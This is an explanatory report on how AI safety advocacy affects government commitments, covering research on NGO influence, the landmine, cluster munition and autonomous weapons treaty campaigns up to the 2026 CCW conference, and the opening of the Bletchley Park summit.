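# How AI safety advocacy influences government commitments at summits and international forums

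## Access, influence and commitment: what the words mean and how influence is tested

AI safety advocacy is the work of organisations that try to persuade governments to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms that concern them range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to humans losing control of AI systems. Few governments treated this as a diplomatic issue before 2023. In November of that year Britain hosted an international summit on it at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India held later summits. Advocacy groups attended some of these meetings, briefed members of parliament and spoke at United Nations events. Over the same period governments signed declarations, founded institutes to test AI models and, in some places, passed laws.

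It is hard to establish whether the advocacy produced any of these results. A group has access when it gets a formal or informal opportunity to put its case to decision-makers. It has influence only if a government's text, decision or conduct changes in a way it would not have without the group. A government can change its text at a group's request without binding itself to anything.

### Who takes part

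Several groups concentrate on severe risk. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, collected signatures for a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI, in London, lobbies legislators for limits on superintelligence, hypothetical AI that would far exceed human abilities in most fields. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, runs street protests and volunteer lobbying for an international halt. The Future Society, a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, does more consultation and policy drafting than campaigning.

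Other groups focus on rights and on harms that people already suffer. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London researches how data and AI affect people and society. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of technology companies and the effects of AI on workers and the public. Their requests sometimes overlap with those of the severe-risk groups. For example, both camps have asked for outside scrutiny of AI companies, but they often disagree about what a summit should prioritize.

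Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are the likely targets of any rule, and they also take part in the discussions and ask for particular rules. Host governments have the most influence at a summit because they decide whom to invite and usually write the first draft of whatever the guests sign.

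### Five levels of commitment

Government commitments differ considerably in what they require, but news reports often don't distinguish between them. The table sorts them by legal and practical weight.

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of concern | Governments recognise a risk or a principle and undertake no specific act | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, on the risks of frontier AI |
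| Voluntary commitment | A government or company promises specific acts, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise | The safety pledges that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024 |
| Funded institution | A government pays for a body with staff and a task | Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models |
| Negotiating mandate | States formally decide to start drafting an international instrument | The UN General Assembly's decision in 2016 to open talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons |
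| Binding rule | A treaty in force or an enacted law creates duties, and a breach has legal consequences | The European Union's AI Act, which provides for fines |

The order is only a rough guide to importance. A well-staffed testing institute may change more than a treaty that no major power has joined. A negotiating mandate is only a decision to hold talks, which can run for years and end without an agreement, especially under a consensus rule, where any participating state can block a decision.

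A minister who signs a summit declaration expresses political support but creates no legal duty. A treaty usually takes three steps: signature, ratification and entry into force. A state signs to indicate that it means to join, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met, typically a set number of ratifications, and then binds only the states that have ratified it. The steps can be many years apart. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate refused to approve it in 1999. The treaty has still not entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several of them have not ratified it.

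Voluntary texts can still matter. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a 1948 resolution of the UN General Assembly, was not legally binding, but states drew on it for the two human rights covenants of 1966, which bind their parties. In smaller ways, a voluntary text can give officials a reason to ask for a budget and critics a sentence to quote when a government does the opposite. These effects are not automatic, so assessing a declaration means checking whether anyone later used it.

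### Routes of access

Groups reach decision-makers in roughly six ways:

- A summit host can invite them. The host chooses whom to admit and to which sessions, and a group that it leaves out has no right of appeal.
- A government or international body can hold a consultation, asking for written or spoken comments on an agenda or a draft. Officials do not have to act on the replies.
- The United Nations can accredit a group, which may then attend certain meetings as an observer and sometimes speak, but never vote.
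- Members of parliament can take a briefing, after which they may ask ministers questions or introduce a bill.
- A government can bring outside experts into its own staff or delegation as advisers.
- Groups can also work from outside, through protests and open letters that put pressure on officials by way of the press and voters.

Accreditation is less exclusive than it sounds. The UN's criteria include an established headquarters, a democratically adopted constitution, competence in the relevant issues and money that comes mainly from members or national affiliates. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, describe the bar as quite low. (NGO stands for non-governmental organisation, the usual term in this research. It is wider than "advocacy group": Tallberg and colleagues count business associations, trade unions and research institutes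 as well.)

Fewer people can advise governments than attend as observers, but advisers probably have more influence. In *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors*, Rietig (2011) studied academics at the UN climate negotiations of 2009 to 2011 by sitting in on 84 meetings and interviewing 21 government representatives. She concluded that academics had the most influence when they gave advice before a government had settled its national position, and when they became insiders with access to the negotiating text.

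Rietig's case also suggests that attendance is a poor measure of influence. More than 30,000 people came to the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, some 20,000 of them from civil society. Access on that scale did not stop heads of state from putting aside the text that negotiators had prepared over many months, and a small group of states drafted the Copenhagen Accord instead.

### How researchers test for influence

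Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about green groups and climate compliance, complain that studies of NGOs have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. Access is easy to mistake for influence because it leaves records, such as guest lists, photographs and speaking slots, while influence mostly does not. The confusion also suits both campaigners, who want donors to believe that the meetings worked, and their opponents, who want the public to believe that lobbyists wrote the policy.

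*NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) uses a stricter definition, in which influence occurs when NGOs intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. Its framework separates the negotiating process from the outcome. For the process, researchers look for effects on how participants understood the issue, what reached the agenda and the positions of key states. For the outcome, they look at its procedural and substantive points. As Rietig sets out the scoring, influence is low if a group was active but affected none of these indicators, medium if it shaped some part of the process, and high if it shaped the process and evidence also links its participation to the outcome.

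The middle grade is useful for studying AI summits, because a group might persuade ministers to discuss loss of human control and still see no trace of the subject in the final text. Anyone judging by the text alone would count this as a failure, while the group would probably claim success in its annual report. Corell and Betsill (2001), in *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, applied the framework to the talks on the Desertification Convention and the Kyoto Protocol, asking the same questions in both cases. Rietig also found the grades useful, but objected that climate talks deal with many issues at once, so a finding about one issue shows little about a group's overall influence. A summit declaration that covers safety, jobs, energy and development in a few pages raises the same difficulty.

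To assign the grades, researchers need evidence about causes. Their main method is process tracing, which means following documents, dates and testimony from the advocate's request to the final decision. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing*, treat it as a way to test claims about causal mechanisms, the steps by which one thing brings about another. They also discuss where a researcher should start and stop, and how to handle equifinality, where different causes can lead to the same result. The starting point matters because a researcher who begins an account of a summit on the day an advocacy group sent its letter will tend to conclude that the letter started the process.

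Tests of influence most commonly begin by comparing requests with drafts. Suzuki, Webb and Small (2021), in *Competing Frames in Global Health Governance*, reviewed 159 documents that interested parties had submitted during the negotiation of a 2018 UN declaration on non-communicable diseases, and sorted the policy positions in them. Including documents from companies and intergovernmental bodies as well as campaigners reduces the risk of crediting one group with a request that others also made. But a match between a request and a text doesn't prove that the request caused the wording. Tallberg and colleagues point out that a group may get an outcome that suits it without having done anything to bring it about, or because of someone else's efforts. They add that a group can also have real influence by holding off opponents, even if the only visible result is that a sentence stayed the same.

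Researchers can ask the participants instead. Officials know which papers they read, though they may prefer to present a decision as their own. Campaigners can report what they sent, but they are badly placed to know what officials had already drafted. Whatever the method, researchers must finally judge what the government would have done without the group's advocacy. Nobody can observe that, so the best substitute is a comparison, for instance with an earlier draft or with a similar government that the group never approached.

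### What a survey of 423 organisations found

Most of this research consists of case studies, often of famous successes such as the campaign against landmines. To look beyond such cases, Tallberg and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 900 NGOs between December 2011 and July 2012. The NGOs worked with five bodies: the central organs of the United Nations, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. The team surveyed the UN groups by telephone, and 223 of 303 completed the questionnaire. It surveyed the others online, and 200 of 597 replied, for a total of 423. Respondents rated their own NGO's overall impact on policy making from 1 (no impact at all) to 10 (extremely high impact). The team also interviewed 19 officials from UN member states and the UN secretariat.

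Their theory is that NGOs exchange information for access to international organisations. These organisations lack expertise and want to know what affected people think, and NGOs can supply both. The exchange gives NGOs some influence because officials cannot fully screen out the slant in the information they receive.

The UN results fit this fairly well. With other factors held constant, each step up a scale of access from 0 to 3 went with about half a point more influence on the ten-point scale, or about 1.6 points from bottom to top. Each step up a scale of information provided, from 0 to 6, went with just under 0.4 of a point, or about 2.3 points from bottom to top. Access was the only factor that mattered in all five organisations. Moving from no opportunities for access to many went with 3.3 points more influence at the UN Environment Programme and 3.6 in the regional bodies, where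 information made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that expertise has less influence on human rights and security, where states guard their control most closely.

Money and staff had no systematic effect in any of the three sets of results. Campaigns to mobilise the public had no reliable positive effect either, and in the regional bodies they were associated with slightly lower influence. The authors interpret this as a sign that groups turn to the public when they cannot get a hearing inside those bodies. A French diplomat told the authors that a message must be "calibrated so that it can fit into the diplomatic process".

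The influence scores are self-ratings, and the same person also rated the group's access. A campaigner who overrates the organisation's standing would score both high, and that alone would produce some of the correlation between access and influence. Tallberg and colleagues checked for bias and found that groups that depend on membership fees, and so have a reason to boast, rated themselves no higher than others. Business groups, which might prefer to play down their influence, rated themselves no lower. These checks rule out some differences between types of group, but not exaggeration common to all of them. Causation could also run the other way, since officials may give access to groups that are already influential. Tallberg and colleagues call for future work with measures of objective influence.

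Other evidence counts against the finding on public campaigns. *Public pressure versus lobbying*, a working paper on environmental groups, concludes that they influence climate negotiations most through the public pressure they build with the media. Both results may be right, because the survey averages over everything these organisations do, most of which gets no press coverage, whereas the media closely follow heads of government at a climate summit. The importance of access is also disputed. Rietig cites Betsill's argument that influence does not decline when organisers restrict access, but replies that this holds only for groups whose government contacts let them get round the restriction. Rietig's position seems more plausible, and it implies that closed summits favour groups that already know the officials.

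Unlike the five organisations in the survey, AI summits have no permanent accreditation system, so access depends on each year's host. A strong average link between access and influence at the UN makes it reasonable to look for influence at a summit, but it cannot show that a particular invitation changed a particular text.

### A worked example

Suppose a group called the Lantern Trust sends a brief to the host of an AI summit in March. The brief asks governments to declare that developers should "stop deployment when operators can no longer correct a model". In June the summit declaration contains that phrase almost word for word, and the Trust announces a victory.

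One explanation is influence, meaning that an official read the brief, liked the sentence and put it into the draft, where it would not otherwise have appeared. Another is that the Trust and the official both copied from a January report by an international scientific panel, which used much the same words. A third is that the host government's ministry had settled on the position the previous autumn, and invited the Trust partly because it could rely on the Trust to praise it.

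The matching words fit all three explanations about equally well, so on their own they should hardly change a neutral observer's view. Dated drafts would help more. Suppose the February draft lacks the sentence and the April draft has it. If the brief was the cause, that pattern has a probability of, say, 90 per cent. If the panel's January report was the cause, the probability is 40 per cent, because the sentence might well have been in the February draft already. If the ministry had made up its mind in the autumn, it is 10 per cent, because the sentence would be expected earlier. An observer who began with equal odds on the three explanations would now weigh them 9 to 4 to 1, which puts influence at about 64 per cent, the shared source at 29 and prior agreement at 7. The figures are invented, but process tracing uses the same reasoning, in which evidence supports an explanation only in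 so far as that explanation predicts it better than the others do.

An email showing that the drafter pasted in the Trust's paragraph would raise the first figure a lot. It would not show whether the drafter would have written the same thing in other words without the brief. And if the declaration is only a statement of concern, developers are as free to deploy in July as they were in May, even if the Trust is proven to have influenced the wording.

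## Weapons treaty campaigns from landmines to autonomous weapons, 1992 to 2026

Campaigns against particular weapons are among the clearest cases of advocacy groups helping to produce binding international law. Coalitions of NGOs worked with small groups of willing governments to secure treaties banning antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though many armies held these weapons. A third coalition has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2012. In November 2026 it got two more years of talks, with no guarantee that the result will be binding.

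All three campaigns put their case to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that now has 128 member states. Members add protocols for particular types of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The first two campaigns got their treaties after sympathetic governments gave up on the CCW and negotiated elsewhere.

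### Landmines and cluster munitions

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them, often years after a war has ended. The campaign brought survivors and deminers to meet diplomats. Its first big chance to win a ban came in 1995 and 1996, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Member states tightened an existing protocol on mines, but several military powers would not accept a ban, and decisions required consensus, so they were able to block one.

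Canada then invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996 and let campaigners take part. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting everyone back to sign a ban before the end of 1997, which surprised most of the diplomats. Over the next year, a core group that included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway and South Africa prepared the treaty. Austria wrote the drafts, while the campaign commented on them and lobbied undecided governments. The final talks took place in Oslo in September 1997, under a rule that let two-thirds of the states adopt a text if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, failed to get it and did not sign. In December, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which entered into force in 1999.

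The second campaign, against cluster munitions, went much the same way. These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. In November 2006, the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate on them, and Norway announced its own process as that conference closed. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which NGOs had founded in 2003, worked alongside a core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The Dublin rules also allowed a two-thirds vote. Nobody called one, but the rule meant that a government wanting a weaker text had to persuade others and could not block the treaty by withholding its consent. States signed the convention in Oslo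 that December.

Campaigners had close access in both processes. But many of the same people had lobbied the same governments inside the CCW in 1995 and 1996 without winning a ban. The main change in the following year was the forum. A government made that change by calling a conference, which the campaign could request but could not call itself.

### Did the bans change countries that never joined?

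The drawback of leaving the CCW was that the biggest military powers stayed out. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have joined neither treaty.

Some of these countries changed their conduct anyway. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey that the campaign itself publishes, counted more than 50 countries that had once produced anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen in recent years. Open trade in the mines has almost stopped. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. Not all of this restraint resulted from the treaties. The US Congress halted mine exports in 1992, five years before the Ottawa Treaty, and the early campaign was at most partly responsible for that decision.

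The war in Ukraine is strong evidence against the bans' effectiveness. Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions there on a large scale since 2022. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and in the same year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The bans seem to have affected production, trade and countries at peace more than the conduct of non-members in a major war.

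### The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2025

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. It works from sensor data and a stored target profile, so its user may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that this definition excludes many military drones, because a remote pilot may make every targeting decision.

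Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012, and in April 2013 it and other NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has more than 300 member organisations. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot meaningfully control, with limits on the rest. In November 2013, seven months after the launch, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold expert discussions. That is very quick by diplomatic standards and suggests that the campaign had real influence over the agenda. But the campaign was not the only possible cause. A UN human rights rapporteur, Christof Heyns, had called for a moratorium that spring, and the French ambassador who chaired the CCW that year promoted the idea of holding discussions.

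The Future of Life Institute joined in with open letters. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed its July 2015 letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote directly to the CCW. A third text, in 2018, was a pledge by individuals and organisations not to help develop such weapons. The letters got wide press coverage and showed diplomats that many of the people building the technology were worried about it. They are harder to connect to any particular decision. The CCW's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, but they had been holding yearly meetings on the subject since 2014 and might well have set up the group without the letters.

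The expert group has worked by consensus from the start. At one of its earlier sessions, Russia and the United States objected to references to human control and autonomy as critical issues, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports from inside the talks and favours a treaty. In 2023, 14 states that support a ban, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, put forward a complete draft protocol, but the group did not negotiate on it. The draft appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Later that year, the CCW's members gave the group the narrower job of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

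Meanwhile the treaty's supporters took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It adopted another a year later, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members consider draft disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

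| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | That the Secretary-General collect governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the expert group finish its elements, with later negotiations in view |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That CCW members move on to negotiating an instrument |

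The requests in successive resolutions got stronger, while the majority stayed roughly the same size. The opposition became more powerful when the United States, which had voted for the texts of 2023 and 2024, voted against those of 2025 and 2026. On 29 October 2026 it voted no alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, while China abstained. The latest resolution also doesn't go quite as far as campaigners wanted. It calls for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying that the instrument should be binding, so some of the 163 governments in favour may have been voting for something much weaker than a treaty.

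In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He repeated the appeal that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a special role in the laws of war. Some press reports describe 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations, which understates how far states fell short.

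### What the expert group had agreed

By 2025 the group had a working draft, the "rolling text", and advocates had plenty of opportunity to comment on it. In a November 2025 working paper (CCW, 2025), a group of states wrote that the text had "benefitted from the engagement and expert insights" of the ICRC and NGOs. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained his latest changes in an online consultation for observers, including civil society groups. The working paper is rare direct evidence that outsiders helped to shape a negotiating text, though it doesn't identify which sentences they changed.

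Support for starting negotiations also grew. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, including 66 CCW members.

The text itself became less favorable to the campaign. An earlier version covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered those that can "identify, select, and engage" one. A weapon now had to perform three functions on its own to be covered, and a government could argue that its system performed only two.

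Larger cuts followed at the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. The group then adopted its report by consensus. Under the report, states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an attack, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). States should also be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and should guard against biased data and people trusting the machine too readily. Humans remain responsible for the weapons' use.

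These are sensible precautions, but the ICRC complained that they mostly restate the existing laws of war. The group failed to agree on any prohibition. It left out a ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, although the ICRC said such a ban had wide support.

### Three proposals for the next mandate

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what would come next. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions, and negotiators would start from the elements agreed in September (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and his newsletter gives the most detailed public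 account of the bargaining.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable in a draft of 23 October, which called for a protocol to be ready by 2028. The United States opposed any binding text. In a paper dated 4 November, it argued that governments could update a voluntary document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The table compares these proposals with the eventual decision.

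| Text | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven-state proposal is uncertain evidence of the campaign's influence. It matches what Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC wanted, a treaty on a one-year timetable. Richard Lennane, an ICRC adviser, said that states were responding to the joint appeal from Guterres and Spoljaric. That is plausible, but four of the seven, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, had also belonged to the core group on cluster munitions. These governments have backed humanitarian weapons treaties for two decades and may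 have needed little persuading.

### The Geneva conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

The conference stalled on its first morning when Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, and blocked the agenda. Delegates continued informally, but the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The delay also kept members from carrying out the formal review of how states were applying the convention.

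By the middle of the week, 98 states had nonetheless backed a binding instrument, according to a tally in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. News reports gave figures of around 100. A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

The main source for how the wording changed is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody could define. Overnight, the treaty's supporters made a series of concessions. They first dropped the word "framework", then accepted a mix of binding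 and voluntary provisions on the presumption that the instrument would be a protocol, and finally gave up that presumption.

At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference adopted the revised text shortly before five o'clock.

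Part of this account has independent support. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The official final document does not identify the objectors, and accounts differ on who was to blame. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

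The position of the European powers is even less clear. Antena 3's version of the Guardian report lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, yet also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. France, at least, seems to have been in between. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says France was promoting a mix of binding and voluntary provisions.

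### What "elaborate" means

Under the adopted decision, the expert group will draft, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can put those rules into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028 must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

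The disputed verb, "elaborate", was already in the group's mandate in 2021, when the CCW's review conference told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW, 2022). What the group is asked to elaborate has changed, from measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, at Russia's own suggestion, and it adopted that convention in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, whereas the CCW's experts don't know whether their text will become one, and any member can block the recommendation needed for that to happen.

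The decision is therefore a negotiating mandate only in a loose sense, because states agreed to draft a text but did not agree that it should be a treaty. Some newspapers overstated the outcome. ABC Color, for example, reported that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, although treaty supporters had tried through the night to get the word "negotiations" into the decision and failed.

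### Progress or delay?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". She admitted that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year, but said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. Thöni said the CCW had at last agreed to draft something after more than ten years of discussion. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward". Nakamitsu and the Swiss had reasons to present the week as a success, since she oversees the UN's disarmament work and Switzerland chaired the meeting. But they were right that the CCW had made progress, because no earlier mandate had required the group to write a whole instrument.

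Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the campaign had advised governments before the conference to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but thought the size of the majority for negotiations sent a strong signal. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had decided it was enough to talk about the weapons for a 14th year. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

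The critics have the better case on results so far, since nothing has changed outside the negotiations. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what could happen by 2028. A treaty remains possible, as Nakamitsu says, though the critics are right that Russia or the United States can still prevent one. A reasonable forecast depends on whether either government will drop its objection within two years, and neither showed any sign of doing so in November.

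### Was access the problem, or the decision rule?

Advocates lost access at the end of the talks. Russia's objection pushed the talks into informal sessions, and the decisive bargaining took place behind closed doors. States that had not joined the CCW were also excluded, and Antena 3 reported that Egypt's delegation shouted at the president about this on the last day. If the campaign had been in the room, it might have helped some of the governments that made repeated concessions during the night to resist.

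But the timing suggests that access was not the main obstacle. The United States and Russia had already weakened the expert group's text in early September, ten weeks before the dispute over observers. The campaign had also largely succeeded with the governments that were open to persuasion, and most delegations in the room agreed with it by Wednesday.

By a rough calculation, the campaign had enough support in November to adopt a mandate for a protocol under the two-thirds rule used in Oslo in 1997 and Dublin in 2008. Two-thirds of the CCW's 128 members is 86. The campaign counted 98 supporters, though some may have been outside the CCW. In August, at least 66 of its roughly 70 supporters were members. If the proportion was similar in November, about 92 of the 98 could have voted, which would have been enough even with every other member present and opposed.

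The figure of 98 probably exaggerates the support, though, because a government can safely speak up for a treaty when it knows that Russia will block it. Some of those governments might have hesitated if their votes had counted. One European diplomat told the Guardian that the political will to regulate the weapons had not matched the urgency, according to РБК-Украина. The consensus rule stopped the mandate, but the reluctance of the military powers would limit a treaty under any rule. A majority vote would have produced a negotiation that the leading developers of these weapons opposed, and they could have ignored the result.

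Tallberg and colleagues found in their survey that access correlated with influence across five international organisations, but this case also complicates that finding. In the CCW, access seems to have helped the campaign get the subject onto the agenda and contribute to the draft, which would rate as medium on the scale Rietig describes. It did not help the campaign influence the few governments that had a veto and did not want its advice.

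### The case for leaving the CCW, and the case against

Løvold concluded that states serious about the issue must now go elsewhere. One option is for a willing government to host its own conference, as in Ottawa and Oslo. Another is to go to the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly would also give a voice to countries such as Egypt that have signed the CCW but never ratified it.

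One argument for moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is speed. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states can agree a treaty in 15 months, which is about how long the cluster munition talks took. CCW states last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them in war. It is too late to do the same for autonomous weapons. Brazil's delegate told the conference that forces already use them, and there are reports of them killing civilians in Ukraine.

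Those who would stay argue that a treaty without the main producers would fail to achieve its purpose. Japan's government took this view in a 2024 submission to the UN, calling for effective rather than binding rules and for talks that include every state with the technology. 日本時事新聞 warns that because North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution and China abstained, a treaty made without them could restrict Japan but not its neighbours. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave much the same reason for leaving the Ottawa Treaty.

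A treaty on autonomous weapons might also have less effect on non-members than the landmine treaty did, because it is harder to shame a government for using a weapon when outsiders can't tell whether it did. An inspector can recognise a mine, and a government can count and destroy its stockpile. But the difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely operated one may lie in its software, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in an attack.

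Yet staying in the CCW does not guarantee that the military powers will take part. Even if Russia and the United States let a protocol through in 2028, it would bind each country only if that country joined. Only 111 of the CCW's members have joined the protocol on blinding lasers, one of the convention's successes. The strongest reason to stay is therefore the American argument that these governments would follow nothing stronger than a voluntary text. Supporters who think a voluntary text would not restrain anyone lose little by leaving.

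The 163 votes of October 2026 overstate the likely support for the move. Those governments asked the CCW to negotiate, and some would probably not follow Austria or Mexico to a conference that the United States and Russia boycott. The states that did go could still bind themselves, and the record of earlier treaties suggests they might reduce production and trade well beyond their own borders. That record gives much less reason to expect a change in how Russia fights in Ukraine.

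## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023

On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the first AI summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The two-day summit had no standing membership or decision rule of the kind that slowed the weapons talks in Geneva. The British government chose the subject, the guests and the venue, so advocates had only one government to persuade at the start. This also makes their influence hard to trace, because the early decisions were made in and around the prime minister's office over a few weeks that spring and left few public documents.

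### From the pause letter to the announcement

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted laboratories to pause training anything more powerful for six months, and governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree. They also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

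The British government showed no sign of agreeing. A week later it published a white paper that left AI regulation to existing regulators rather than proposing a new one, and treated existential risk as improbable. In April it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, initially meant to build Britain's own capability in large AI models.

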